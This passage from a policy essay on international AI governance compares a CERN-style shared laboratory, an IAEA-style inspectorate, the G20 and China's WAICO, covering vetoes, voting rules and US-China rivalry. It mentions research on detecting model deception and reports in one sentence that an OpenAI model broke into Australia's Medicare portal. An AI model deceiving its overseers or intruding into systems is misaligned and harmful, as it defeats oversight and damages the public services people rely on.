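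The best argument for a shared laboratory is that it would own its models, so scientists from every member country could examine the weights, retrain the model and repeat one another's tests without asking a company for permission. For instance, they could develop ways to detect deception and check them on a model whose training they fully understood. American and Chinese teams could study the same model, as American and Soviet seismologists measured the same nuclear tests in 1988.

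The difficulty is deciding how capable the laboratory's model should be. If it were two years behind the frontier, it would be fairly safe to share, but a method that detected deception in it might not work on a stronger model. If it were at the frontier, the results would apply, but the laboratory would be competing to build the most advanced AI, and every member would have access to the most dangerous technology available. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public, but an AI laboratory would have to withhold some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model design pathogens.

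The United States and China have already worked together on an expensive machine, the ITER experimental fusion reactor, which is under construction in France and also involves Russia, the European Union and others. When they started, fusion was decades away from commercial use, so the members had little to lose by sharing. In a joint AI project, Chinese scientists who logged in from Beijing might violate the American rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips.

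The voting rules would also need care. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes one organisation in which the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. Many of its decisions require unanimity, however, so any member can block them regardless of its share of the votes. Members of an international AI laboratory might accept unanimity for admitting new countries, but it would be a poor rule for shutting down a dangerous experiment.

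### Staff, vetoes and missing members

The table compares four of these options. It leaves out the scientists' registry because the registry could be part of several of them, though it would fit best in an inspectorate with the power to demand reports.

| Option | Who would appoint the staff | Could a great power veto findings? | Would companies have to cooperate? | Could it work with only one of the two powers? |
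|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Presumably the council or the head of the secretariat | No, two-thirds of those voting can decide | Not under the functions Magliveras lists | Yes for training and standards, but without access to the best American models |
| G20 principles | Nobody, because the country in the chair supplies officials | Yes, because leaders decide by consensus | Only if national laws required it | No, since both are members and either can block a text |
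| Inspectorate on the IAEA pattern | A director general, whom the governing board chooses with the members' approval | Not the findings, but permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto penalties | Yes, under national laws that let inspectors in | Hardly, because neither would submit while the other stayed outside |
| Laboratory on the CERN pattern | A director general, whom the member states choose | No, though members could withhold money | No, because the laboratory would have its own models | Yes, and CERN itself has never had the United States or China as a member |

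A veto over penalties does less damage than a veto over findings. If inspectors reported that China had hidden a large data centre, Beijing could block sanctions in the Security Council, but other governments could still read the report and respond on their own. If Beijing could block the report, they might never learn of the data centre. A body that only publishes findings would therefore be worth having, provided its inspectors can enter the sites they need to see.

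The proposed bodies that could operate without one of the great powers would learn the least about the most dangerous models. WAICO, for example, can train officials in Zambia without American help, but it would need that help to find out how Anthropic's next model performs in a hacking test.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The Trump administration has rejected global AI rules more or less on principle. It voted against the UN's scientific panel, and Trump has called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". LBC reports that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence. He prefers direct deals with China, such as the incident channel and the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, held alongside November's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting.

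There is a reasonable argument for the American position. Most of the strongest models are American, so strict global rules would fall mainly on American companies, while dozens of countries with no frontier developers would help write them. Under WAICO's voting rules, 18 countries could outvote the one that bore most of the burden. Those countries could answer that they also bear the risks. Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI trained the model that broke into its Medicare portal.

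The administration does join international arrangements that it leads, such as Pax Silica, which was set up in late 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Xiao writes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's response to it. The two governments have since competed for members. The European Union has joined Pax Silica, and in October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az (2026), which relays a report based on unnamed sources.

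Shortly before the APEC summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that Beijing would welcome American membership of Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Accepting would mean joining an organisation that China founded and hosts, so Beijing probably risked very little by making the offer. Observer status, which the council can grant to countries that don't join, would be less embarrassing for the United States.

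China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The WAICO agreement commits the organisation to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Yet China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays a report from the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions are partly right, because China supports a UN process that can't inspect its laboratories but has also built a separate organisation where it has more influence and the United States has no vote.

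Magliveras thinks WAICO matters because the UN has produced so little. He argues that the UN's current work on AI can't lead to binding law, so any rules WAICO adopted could become the starting point for a global agreement. WAICO's members would first have to write binding rules on dangerous models. For now, China talks mostly about practical cooperation and training, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

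The help WAICO offers is a good reason for many members to join. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country that builds no frontier models still has to decide whether its hospitals should use them, and it needs people with the expertise to make that decision. The atomic agency won wide support partly because it combined inspections with help for peaceful nuclear technology, but WAICO does not carry out inspections.

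Joining WAICO may make countries dependent on China. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will really shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. Countries that rely on American models face a similar problem, as Britain found in September.

Kenya is the only one of the first 37 WAICO members that also belongs to the International Network, where its testers wrote fraud tasks based on the payment service Kenyans use. It can get training and technology from WAICO, and the Network can provide methods for checking whether that technology is safe in Kiswahili. Neither body gives Kenya the right to see a new model before release.
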